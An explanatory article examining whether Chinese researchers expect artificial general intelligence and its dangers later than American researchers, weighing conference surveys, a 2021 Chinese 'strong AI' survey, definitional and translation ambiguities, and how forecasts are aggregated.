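# Do Chinese researchers expect artificial general intelligence and its dangers later than American researchers do?

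## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people on most or all intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, and some doubt that present methods will lead to it at all. People who compare the two leading AI countries often say that Chinese researchers expect AGI, and the serious dangers it might bring, later than American researchers do.

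The main kinds of evidence conflict. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) found in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that conference authors with a first degree from China expected machines to outperform people at every task decades sooner than those with an American one. But a survey inside China on "strong AI", a good deal of public commentary and some interviews support the claim. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report that interviewees who knew Chinese research circles described widespread scepticism about AI that rapidly improves itself.

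Some of this conflict may be real, and some probably arises because people use different words, answer different questions and count different researchers as Chinese.

### Four names for advanced AI

AGI has no settled definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI or something close to it. They include AI that does most economically valuable work at human level, AI that forms and pursues its own goals, and AI that automates AI research. Language models drafted most of the report, and its authors checked it.

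In China, too, people define AGI in different ways. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has described it as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Song-Chun Zhu, who taught for many years in the United States and now heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks of AGI as an agent that learns and grows step by step, as a child does. In remarks reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he calls Tongtong, a simulated child he created, the first AGI agent, so by his definition AGI already exists in some form.

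The big conference surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which sets a much higher bar. HLMI is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including plumbing and nursing as well as mathematics. Earlier surveys set a lower bar. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey first published in 2016, Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

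The main Chinese survey uses "strong AI" to mean AI at human level. That is an easier target than HLMI, which requires beating every worker on both quality and price, so dates for the two are not directly comparable. Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. Wu distinguishes it from AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* quotes him as calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

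Suppose a roboticist in Shanghai expects software to match a typical professional at most intellectual tasks by 2032, and to match people at all of them, including learning new skills, by 2037. She expects it to far surpass the best scientists, lawyers and strategists by 2042. But robots take time to build and to make cheap, however good the designs, so she does not expect one to rewire an old house for less than an electrician charges until 2060. She would then give 2032 as the date for AGI, if it means most intellectual tasks, 2037 for strong AI, 2042 for superintelligence and 2060 for HLMI. If an American with the same beliefs were asked about AGI and she were asked about HLMI, the American would seem to expect advanced AI 28 years sooner than she does.

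Researchers' forecasts can differ by decades between two similar questions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. A smaller group was asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, and the authors do not know what accounts for the 69-year gap. Any difference between countries has to be read with that gap in mind.

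### The two readings of 通用人工智能

Translation adds a further difficulty. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) literally means "general artificial intelligence". Readers can take it to mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI, such as existing chatbots that draft letters, translate and write code.

Specialists disagree about which reading is normal, even within Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET told Kuo, who interviewed them for *The Diplomat*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the Chinese and English terms interchangeable. Chinese authors often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese phrase. The Chinese term's origin also supports Hannas and Chang's view. Pei Wang, a colleague of the American researcher Ben Goertzel, proposed it for the same concept that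 Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI.

CSET's translator takes the other view in a note to Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview from a Chinese financial news site. The note justifies the term "general purpose AI" on the ground that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI, not one that resembles human cognition. The interview fits that rule poorly, because Zhu asks for more than broad capability. He wants a system that can complete unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing and act on its own values.

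The same ambiguity in official documents affects how outsiders judge the state's intentions. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, by Heide, notes that the state-run *Economic Daily* then defined the term by universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn, which is closer to AGI. A *People's Daily* article cited by ChinaTalk, published a couple of months after the meeting, contrasted the term only with specialised AI. China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 mentions "exploring pathways" towards 通用人工智能. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), by AI Safety in China, notes that the term is ambiguous and that "exploring pathways" does not imply a near date. The Jamestown Foundation concludes that China is pursuing AGI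 as a top priority, but it draws on other official documents, from the national AI development plan of 2017 to the government's "AI+" policy of August 2025 on spreading AI through the economy.

The term alone cannot settle who is right. A writer who adds "AGI" in brackets, or goes on to describe human-level machines, has chosen the stronger reading; otherwise the meaning stays open. Someone who takes the weaker reading will name an early year or say that the technology already exists. The ambiguity could therefore make Chinese forecasts look too early, but it is a poor explanation for forecasts that look late.

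### Three questions in one

"Timelines" are estimates of when some level of AI will arrive. Commentary on Chinese timelines often mixes up when anyone at all will build AGI, when Chinese companies will catch up with American ones, and when AI will become seriously dangerous.

Doubting that Chinese labs will catch up with American ones does not imply pessimism about AGI. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a summit at Tsinghua University that American labs had ten to a hundred times the computing resources of their Chinese counterparts, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. A person can believe that this gap will last for twenty years and also expect a company in San Francisco to build AGI in three.

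Sarma and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI under any definition. A system well short of general intelligence can still help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats part of this danger as a present problem. American models have already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models will probably soon be able to do the same.

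The claim joins two propositions, that Chinese researchers expect AGI later than American researchers do and that they expect its dangers later, and the evidence could support one but not the other. A security engineer in Beijing might expect AGI in 2055 and Chinese companies to catch up in 2028, but think AI already makes cyberattacks dangerously easy. She would fit the claim about AGI and contradict it about danger. A colleague who did the opposite might expect AGI in 2031 and no catching up before 2045. He might worry about loss of control (people no longer being able to correct or stop an AI system) only much later still, because he thinks of AGI as a very capable tool with no goals of its own. His position is coherent. Sarma and colleagues allow that a system could count as AGI on an economic definition yet lack the autonomy that raises safety concerns.

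### Who counts as a Chinese researcher

A researcher can be classed as Chinese or American by at least four criteria: where they took their first degree, where they work now, who employs them, and which language they publish in. These criteria often conflict. For example, someone with a first degree from Tsinghua might earn a doctorate in California, work there for an American AI company and publish in English. That person is Chinese by first degree but American by the other three criteria. An engineer in the Beijing office of an American company is Chinese by place of work but American by employer.

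Sorting researchers by where they studied can give a different result from sorting them by where they work, because many researchers educated in China work in the United States. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues used respondents' undergraduate institution as a stand-in for country of origin, and they note that many of the Asian respondents had since moved to study or work outside Asia. This method makes sense if people form their expectations early, from their schooling or the culture around them. But if they get them from colleagues and from watching new models improve, place of work matters more, and a survey sorted by first degree is rather weak evidence of what researchers in China think.

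An effect of employer can be mistaken for an effect of nationality. Field and colleagues found that researchers at the leading American AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A comparison of Chinese professors with American company staff would therefore probably show a gap in expected dates even if nationality had no effect.

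Some of the people in these comparisons are not AI researchers. Lu Chuanying, who calls AGI timelines generally over-optimistic in *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition* (2026), is a scholar of international relations. AEI, an American think tank, contrasts American "officials and researchers", who are absorbed by safety and AGI, with Chinese policymakers, who care more about spreading AI through the economy. That may be a fair account of the two policy debates, but it doesn't show what Chinese researchers expect.

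### How a group arrives at a year

Forecasters are rarely confident about a single date, so a set of probabilities is more informative, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In this example, the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to happen by 2045. That is different from predicting that it will happen in 2045, and the forecaster may still be very uncertain about the timing. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

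To combine many people, the conference surveyors ask each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. They fit a smooth curve through each person's three points, so that every respondent has an estimated probability for every year, and then average all the curves. The group's 50% year is the year in which the average reaches 50%. Here is an invented group of three:

| Forecaster | Chance of AGI by 2030 | Chance of AGI by 2045 | Own 50% year |
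|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 96% | 2030 |
| B | 15% | 44% | 2050 |
| C | 1% | 10% | 2110 |
| Average of the three | 22% | 50% | – |

The group's 50% year is 2045, a date that none of the three would give. The median of their individual 50% years is 2050, and the mean is 2063. The same opinions can therefore produce figures 18 years apart, so a Chinese and an American figure are comparable only if the surveyors summarised the answers in the same way.

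The wording of the question also affects forecasts. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated the years by which HLMI would reach given probabilities, and the other half estimated its probability by given years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. Forecasts also change between surveys. The 50% year for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Comparing an older survey from one country with a newer one from the other could therefore show a national difference that is due only to the survey dates.

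### The kinds of evidence

Surveys put one question to many people, but the answers depend heavily on the wording and on who chooses to reply. Public forecasts by well-known scientists and company heads come with a name and a date, but the speaker may benefit from making them. Zhu, in remarks published by Geopolitechs, says that most company people who talk about AGI want funding and attention. Interviews and technical writings give people's reasons, but they cover few people, who are not randomly selected. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, spoke to 25, and call their own international comparisons speculative. Official texts carry the authority of the state, but officials write them to direct ministries and companies, so what they omit is weak evidence about what Chinese researchers believe. For example, Toner observes in *Forum* that the public summary of the Politburo's April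 2025 session on AI mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.

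## Surveys of authors at international AI conferences

The main evidence against the claim that Chinese researchers expect artificial general intelligence later than American researchers do comes from surveys of people who publish at the large machine-learning conferences. In the 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected advanced AI sooner than those who took theirs in North America. But in 2019 most of the Asian-educated respondents worked outside Asia, so the surveys are weaker evidence about researchers in China.

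| Survey | Answers on HLMI | 50% year, all respondents | Difference by region of first degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2061 | Asia 2046, North America 2090 |
| 2019 | 289 | 2060 | Asian-educated gave waits 38–39% shorter than North American-educated |
| 2022 | 461 | 2060 | Asian-educated sooner than North American-educated |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | Asian-educated 11 years sooner than everyone else combined |

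The 2019 survey used a somewhat easier target than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

### The 2016 survey

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors who had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the survey's content, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about the future of AI. The surveyors used two versions of the question and averaged the fitted curves, as they did again in 2023.

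Respondents as a whole gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years (2061). Those with a first degree from Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years (2046), and those with one from North America within 74 years (2090). The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China at 28 years (2044) and the United States at 76 years (2092).

The Asian-educated respondents might have differed from the North Americans in other ways, such as being younger. To check, the surveyors ran a regression, which estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with earlier or later dates when the others are held equal. They related the logarithm of each person's 50% point, in years from the survey, to gender, citations, seniority, the version of the question and the region of the first degree. Region made a clear difference, but citations and seniority did not.

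The coefficient for North America is 1.05, with a standard error of 0.21. Asia is missing from the list of regional coefficients, so it is the baseline. Because the outcome is a logarithm, the coefficient corresponds to a ratio of *e* to the power 1.05, or about 2.9. A North American-educated respondent therefore expected a wait about 2.9 times as long as an otherwise similar Asian-educated one. If the Asian-educated respondent said 30 years, the North American-educated one would say about 86. The size of the gap is uncertain, but the 95% range for the ratio, roughly 1.9 to 4.3, is entirely above 1, which means a longer expected wait for the North American-educated respondent.

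This reading depends on how the surveyors coded region. They write that they "standardized inputs", which could mean that they rescaled the regional variables as well as the numerical ones. The coefficient would then describe less than the full difference between Asia and North America, and the full ratio would be about ten. The simple medians rule that out, because the North American median is 2.5 times the Asian one and the American median is 2.7 times the Chinese one, both close to 2.9.

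Given the answers from other regions, it may be as accurate to call North Americans' forecasts unusually late as to call Asians' unusually early. Europeans predicted waits about 1.7 times as long as the Asian-educated did. People who had studied in the Middle East predicted slightly shorter waits than the Asian-educated, but they were few and the difference could easily be chance.

### How the gap changes with the question

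Some respondents also estimated when machines could take over particular jobs. The table gives the median number of years from 2016, by region of first degree.

| Job | Asia | Europe | North America | North America minus Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 |
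| Every occupation | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 64.4 |

Respondents educated in Asia gave earlier dates than the North Americans for every job, but the gap varied widely. Both groups expected automating truck drivers' work to be feasible around 2026. They were about ten years apart on surgeons (2047 and 2057) and about 64 years apart on the automation of every occupation (2120 and 2185).

The percentage gap between North American and Asian-educated researchers varies by occupation. A fixed percentage would have explained this pattern, since it makes a larger gap in years when the event is far away. North Americans expected to wait twice as long as Asian-educated researchers for the automation of retail salespeople, 13% longer for AI researchers and only 4% longer for truck drivers. Europeans expected the automation of AI researchers earliest, by 29 years. So the survey doesn't support a general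 rule that Asian-educated researchers expect progress to be two or three times as fast.

The Asian-educated respondents' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. They put HLMI, which covers every task including AI research, at 2046, but the automation of AI researchers at 2125. They even expected machines to be able to do every occupation about five years before machines could do the work of AI researchers. North Americans were inconsistent in the same way, with 50 years between their dates for HLMI and AI researchers, compared with 79 for the Asian-educated.

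Part of this inconsistency is probably noise. The surveyors gave the questions to random subsets of respondents, and only 97 people answered about the automation of every occupation. If the regional mix was the same as in the whole survey, about 30 of them had studied in Asia. Still, a 79-year inconsistency within one group is larger than the 44-year gap between the two regions on HLMI. The Asian-educated respondents are unlikely to have held a settled view that human-level AI was three decades away. They may have taken the broad question about "every task" less literally than the North Americans did, and answered more like them when they had a particular job in mind.

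### Whether the difference survived in 2019

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report a second survey, carried out mostly in autumn 2019. They contacted all 2,652 authors at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and received 524 responses, of which 289 were usable for the main forecast. Overall, respondents gave an even chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

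This time the surveyors used North America as the baseline, so a negative coefficient means that a group gave earlier dates. In a model with only personal characteristics such as gender and years since graduation, the coefficient for Asia was −0.472. They then added controls for citations, type of workplace, conference, familiarity with AI safety, the version of the question and how good or bad respondents expected the effects of such AI to be. The regional difference did not shrink, as the coefficient became −0.495, with a standard error of 0.230.

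Converted as before, the two coefficients mean that Asian-educated respondents gave waits 38% and 39% shorter than North Americans did. Someone who would otherwise have said 60 years would say about 37. The paper's text gives the difference as 49%, apparently because the authors read a coefficient as a percentage. According to the text, only the version of the question was significant in the full model, but the paper's table marks the Asian coefficient as significant at the 5% level. The table seems to be right, since the coefficient is just over twice its standard error.

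But that is fairly weak support. A researcher who tests a dozen or more characteristics will often find one that passes the 5% test by luck, so statisticians require stronger evidence when there are more tests. Zhang and colleagues write that none of their significant results would survive such a correction, and they ask anyone citing the results to mention it. The warning matters most for differences that nobody was looking for. This one had already appeared in 2016, in the same direction and among similar people, so the 2019 result is somewhat more credible than it would be on its own.

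The survey does not establish that the gap had narrowed since 2016. North Americans expected to wait about 1.6 times as long as the Asian-educated, compared with 2.9 times in the earlier survey, but both estimates have wide uncertainty ranges that overlap, and the two surveys asked about different targets.

The team also surveyed the 2016 respondents again, which could have shown whether those from Asia had changed their minds. Only 84 replied, and the team could match 49 to their earlier forecasts. People with first degrees from Asia made up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who did not. That leaves at most a dozen people from Asia, too few to show a regional trend.

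### Why 44 years did not become 11

Grace and colleagues repeated their survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents (a 17% response rate), and in October 2023, with 2,778 (15%). For the 2023 survey they added authors from four more venues to those from NeurIPS and ICML. They report that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with an Asian first degree expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with a North American one. The main text of their paper gives the direction of the 2022 difference but not its size.

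In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. This figure is not directly comparable with the 44-year gap from 2016, which was between Asia and North America alone. The 2023 comparison group included 499 Europeans, 414 North Americans and 72 people from other regions. In 2016, Europeans expected HLMI later than Asians but earlier than North Americans. If Europeans still expected it earlier than North Americans in 2023, including them would make the gap look smaller even if nobody from Asia or North America had changed their mind.

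The published figures allow a rough comparison on equal terms. When two groups' curves are averaged, the result reaches 50% at a date between the two groups' dates. In 2016 the curve for Asian-educated respondents reached 50% at 30 years and the curve for the whole sample at 45, so the curve for everyone else must have reached it later than 45. Everyone else's wait was therefore more than 15 years longer, and more than 1.5 times as long. In 2023 the whole sample's figure was 24 years and the two groups were 11 years apart, which puts the Asian-educated between 13 and 24 years and everyone else between 24 and 35. Everyone else's wait was then about 1.5 to 1.8 times as long.

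These limits are approximate because some respondents' regions are unknown. They suggest that the gap narrowed from more than 15 years to 11, though by far less than the reported figures seem to imply. Everyone's forecasts had become much shorter in the meantime, so the proportional difference may not have changed.

In the 2023 survey, respondents educated in Asia gave a median 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, while those educated in North America and those educated in Europe each gave 5%. On a broader question about the long-run effects of HLMI, the Asian-educated group gave a higher median chance of an extremely good outcome than the North American-educated group (15% against 10%) and the same chance of an extremely bad one (5%), so it was hardly more pessimistic overall. These answers count against the idea that researchers from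 Asia think catastrophe less likely, but they do not show when respondents expect any danger.

### How far the results apply to researchers in China

Most of the Asian-educated authors in these surveys may have been working in the West. In the 2019 survey, which has the clearest figures, 39% of respondents had taken their first degree in Asia, but only 12% worked there, while 54% worked in North America. So at most about three in ten of the Asian-educated respondents worked in Asia.

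A minority of that size could hold the opposite view without affecting the median. Suppose a survey reaches 100 authors with first degrees from China. Seventy live abroad and expect HLMI in 25 years, while the thirty who live in China expect it in 80. The group's median is 25 years, far earlier than the American figure of 76 from 2016, even though every author living in China expects HLMI later than the typical American does.

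The surveys give no evidence that opinion is divided like this, and the error could go the other way. Many of the Asian-educated researchers had American or European colleagues and followed the same research, but still gave earlier dates. If living abroad had pulled their views towards those of their colleagues, researchers who stayed in Asia might expect HLMI even sooner. But people who are unusually excited about AI may be more likely to move abroad to work on it. Comparing authors who studied in the same country but now work in different ones would help test these explanations. The regressions by Zhang and colleagues did not include region of work, and 12% of their 289 forecasters would be only about 35 people, spread across Asia.

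In the 2016 survey, the Chinese median of 28 years until high-level machine intelligence is probably based on about 35 people, and the American median on about 45. The Chinese count is inferred from the 259 answers to this question and from records used to recontact the respondents in 2019, which imply that about one in seven had a first degree from China. Samples of this size can detect the 48-year gap between the two medians, but the exact medians are not very reliable. Regional comparisons in later surveys use larger samples, including 624 Asian-educated respondents in 2023, but they group China with India, Japan, South Korea and the rest of Asia.

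Where someone earned their first degree is also an imperfect guide to where they come from. Zhang and colleagues cite research that found it misclassifies up to 20% of people. This is a smaller problem than relying on residence. If the mistakes are random, they mix people from different regions together, which makes the measured difference between the groups smaller than the true one.

Selection by venue is harder to assess. Everyone in these surveys had published in English, in competitive international venues. An engineer at a Chinese company who never publishes, or a professor who writes mainly for Chinese journals, could not take part. When Grace and colleagues expanded their survey from two venues to six, NeurIPS and ICML authors had very similar opinions to the full sample. This is some evidence that the choice of international venues had little effect on the results, but it does not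 cover people who do not publish in them.

Some groups of invitees were also less likely to reply. In 2023, people living in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The shortage of industry researchers could make Americans seem to expect AGI later than they do, because Field and colleagues found company staff confident about automated AI research. However, the surveys show little sign of this. In 2019 academics predicted slightly longer waits than other respondents, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

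The wording of the question cannot easily explain the regional gap, because respondents received one version or the other at random. But its effect shows how loosely people held their forecasts. In 2016 the regional difference was much larger than the effect of wording, which changed the expected wait by about 29%. In 2023 the wording moved the 50% date by 17 years, more than the 11-year gap between respondents educated in Asia and everyone else. Only 7.6% of respondents that year said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Most of the others probably gave something closer to a quick impression than a considered view.

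### The age of the answers

Authors who replied in October 2023 had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, whereas the 2016 survey took place before modern chatbots existed. The overall forecast changed by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which is more than the regional gap measured in 2023.

AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2022 and 2023 surveys, surveyed conference authors again in December 2024. In the results, published in September 2026, the combined forecast of all respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, five years earlier than the 2023 forecast. The combined forecast doesn't show whether respondents educated in Asia still expected HLMI sooner than those educated in North America. That gap could have closed without the Asian-educated becoming more sceptical, if the North American group had moved its dates forward faster. The figure most relevant to the claim, a 50% chance of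 HLMI by 2044 according to people who had studied in China, is now ten years old.

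## Surveys carried out inside China

The main survey in China on when human-level AI will arrive took place in 2021. The most common answer was 2050, and the survey gives little reason to think that people in China expected human-level AI later than Americans did. At least one later study misreads it as showing that about 90% of respondents expected "strong AI" only after 2120.

### The strong AI survey

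Zeng and Sun's *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* reports 1,032 valid responses from 18 May to 14 July 2021. The team of Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, posted a 13-question form online and spread it through WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Respondents were anonymous and could skip questions. Four Chinese AI organisations also invited 63 experts who held fellowships or similar honours.

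Only about 300 respondents (29%) worked in AI, roughly half of them as scholars and half in technology development. Another 27% worked in other natural sciences, 5% were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and 38% had other occupations. Anyone could fill in the form, so people already interested in the subject were probably more likely to do so. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI experts may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. If that happened here, Chinese researchers as a whole were more sceptical than the results suggest.

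Zeng and Sun define strong AI as "the combination" of superintelligence and AGI, and they require AGI to match humans in all aspects of intelligence. Respondents could have thought that strong AI only had to reach human level, or that it had to exceed it. Those who thought it had to exceed human level would probably have given a later date.

More than 76% of the respondents who worked in AI thought strong AI was achievable, and other groups answered similarly. Most respondents did not expect it within ten years. The most popular choice of date was 2050, followed by "after 2120".

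Few of the invited experts expected autonomous AI (AI that can adapt to challenges in its environment) to reach human level by 2030. When asked which animal's level it could reach at most by then, fewer than 5%, or about three people, chose humans. About 21% chose the fruit fly and 16% the rat, while 27% thought there would be no autonomous AI at all.

### Where the 90% comes from

The misreading starts with the report's own summary, in which Zeng and Sun write that around 90% of participants thought strong AI "even more promising" after 2120. Their fuller account explains that this figure counts everyone who chose any date, from the earliest option through "after 2120". That was 89.08% of all respondents and 87.88% of those in AI. The remaining 11 or 12% presumably chose "never" or gave no answer.

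This total does not show how late people expected strong AI to be, since it would have been the same if all of the 89% had chosen 2030. Fewer people chose "after 2120" than 2050, and the two shares together cannot exceed 89%, so the share who chose "after 2120" must have been below 45%. More than half of those who gave a date therefore chose one no later than 2120.

Corvino and Li (2024) nevertheless write in *Survey*, their own study of Chinese students, that around 90% of Zeng and Sun's respondents believed strong AI would appear only after 2120. A reader would naturally conclude from this that Chinese researchers thought AGI was a century away.

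Some respondents still seemed deeply sceptical. Nearly a quarter of those in AI did not say that strong AI was achievable, but only 12% gave no date. Some of those who chose "after 2120" may have doubted that it would ever happen.

### The comparison with surveys abroad

Zeng and Sun conclude that their respondents expected strong AI with "some delay" compared with people outside China. They were comparing their results with a survey in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017). Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Australia, asked authors from two AI conferences and a group of robotics experts to estimate the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do most human professions.

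The table shows his results alongside the Chinese results and those of an earlier poll that Zeng and Sun also cite. In that poll, the American AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) about superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records their answers.

| Who answered | Target | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 AAAI Fellows, 2016 | Superintelligence | None within 10 years, 7.5% in 10–25 years, 67.5% later, 25% never |
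| 200 AI conference authors, 2017 | Most human professions | 50% chance by 2061, 90% by 2109 |
| 101 robotics experts, 2017 | Most human professions | 50% chance by 2065, 90% by 2118 |
| 1,032 people in China, 2021 | Strong AI | 2050 most common, "after 2120" second, about 11% chose no date |

Zeng and Sun compare their 89% with Walsh's dates of 2109 and 2118, but the comparison cannot show a delay because the figures measure different things. The Chinese 89% is a share of people, and it includes both those who were confident of 2050 and those who chose the most distant option. Walsh's 90% is a level of confidence, which Zeng and Sun misread as a share of scholars. The typical AI expert in his survey thought there was a 90% chance of such machines by 2109. Walsh's dates are also uncertain, because his last dated option was 2100 and anything later depends on how far he assumed "after 2100"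 to extend.

His 50% years, 2061 and 2065, are more useful, and they don't suggest that Chinese respondents expect later dates either. Both are later than 2050, the most common Chinese answer. The comparison is rough because the most common answer need not be the median, and the large group who chose "after 2120" would pull the Chinese median later.

Etzioni's poll is closer to the Chinese survey, because his respondents also chose from a few periods. A quarter of the AAAI Fellows said that superintelligence would never arrive, while about 81% of the honoured Chinese experts thought strong AI was achievable. The small difference may be because superintelligence is harder to achieve than strong AI. These results show no sign that senior Chinese researchers were more sceptical than their foreign counterparts.

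None of these comparisons separates Americans from other researchers outside China. In the 2016 conference survey, Americans gave a median date of 2092 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), compared with 2061 worldwide. A Chinese forecast of 2070 would therefore have been nine years later than the worldwide date but 22 years earlier than the American one. Even if Zeng and Sun had shown that Chinese researchers expect HLMI later than the rest of the world does, they would not have shown that Chinese researchers expect it later than Americans do.

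### Different questions, different impressions

Suppose a researcher in Hangzhou gives strong AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, 30% by 2050, 50% by 2065 and 90% by 2120. She would say yes if a surveyor asked whether it is possible by 2050, but no if asked whether she expects it by then, because she thinks it will probably take longer. She would answer 2065 if asked when it will be 50% likely, and 2120 if asked when she would be nearly sure of it.

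Suppose an American colleague thinks progress will be slower and gives a 20% chance by 2050 and 50% by 2075. He too would agree that strong AI is possible by 2050. The Chinese researcher expects it ten years sooner than he does, but readers will conclude that the Chinese are more sceptical if one newspaper reports that Americans think strong AI is possible by 2050 and another reports that Chinese researchers do not expect it before then.

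Zeng and Sun's respondents had to choose a single date. Some may have chosen the year they thought most likely, and others a year they were confident would be late enough. Their answers could therefore be later than those of people with the same beliefs who were asked for the year by which the chance reaches 50%.

### Why the domestic and conference surveys seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from misreading the 90% figure. The Chinese survey's most common answer was 2050, only six years later than the 2044 median for Chinese-educated authors in the 2016 conference survey. It was also ten years earlier than the worldwide forecast of 2060 in the 2019 and 2022 conference surveys, the two closest to it in time.

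The large share of respondents from outside AI is unlikely to have made the Chinese dates later, because non-experts in other surveys have tended to expect advanced AI sooner than experts do. In Walsh's survey, readers of a news article about AI gave advanced AI a 50% chance by 2039, 22 years before the AI experts' date. In GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a survey of the American public, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2026, 35 years before the conference authors' date.

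Where respondents live could still affect their answers. Zeng and Sun set out to survey people in China, while most of the Asian-educated authors in the conference surveys probably worked abroad. The many answers of "after 2120" may come from a group of firm sceptics within China whom the conference surveys mostly missed. Testing this would require asking researchers working in China and in the United States the same question, with the same definition, which neither set of surveys did.

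### Later surveys on severe risk

Two later surveys in China covered risk but gave no expected dates. In the spring of 2023, after an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI more powerful than GPT-4, Zeng's Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence surveyed 566 people across China. A third supported the pause or a broader one on all large models, 31% opposed it, and 30% thought it would not work. Among people who worked on large models, 46% were opposed, but 81% wanted mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for such models.

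Some supporters of a pause feared loss of control or a threat to human existence, and perhaps thought the danger was fairly close. Others worried about unemployment or misuse, and a person can want a pause for those reasons while expecting AGI in 2100. Some respondents who opposed a pause or thought it useless did not believe that large models would lead to real intelligence.

Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, two of the most prestigious in China, from 18 to 20 April 2024. Half agreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, and about a third disagreed. Tsinghua students, who said they knew more about AI, were less likely to agree than Peking students. Only 17% of all the students were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% were not. The students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, as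 American adults had in a similar survey, so that result does not point to a national difference.

The students' lack of worry seems to conflict with the strong AI survey, in which 68% of respondents, and 72% of the honoured experts, said that strong AI would pose a risk to human existence. The difference in wording may explain much of this conflict. Zeng and Sun asked about the danger of strong AI, while Corvino and Li asked how worried students were about AI as an eventual threat. Someone who thinks strong AI would be very dangerous, but that nobody will build it for a century, could answer yes to Zeng and Sun's question and still not be worried.

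Surveys of Chinese students, even those at good universities, are weak evidence of what Chinese researchers expect, and recent polls of the Chinese public are weaker still. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cites a survey in which 69% of Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. This result doesn't show when, or whether, they expect AGI.

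### The lack of a recent survey

There appears to be no published survey from 2025 or 2026 on when researchers in China expect AGI. The 2021 survey is a poor substitute, because respondents answered it more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Zeng and Sun note that people in China discussed strong AI and AGI much less in 2021 than when the report was published.

A small international poll gives some idea of how far opinion may have moved. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 22% said that AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll defined AGI as AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is easier to achieve than strong AI. The poll had too few respondents, and its definition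 was too different, to show how much of the change is real or whether researchers in China have changed their minds to the same extent.

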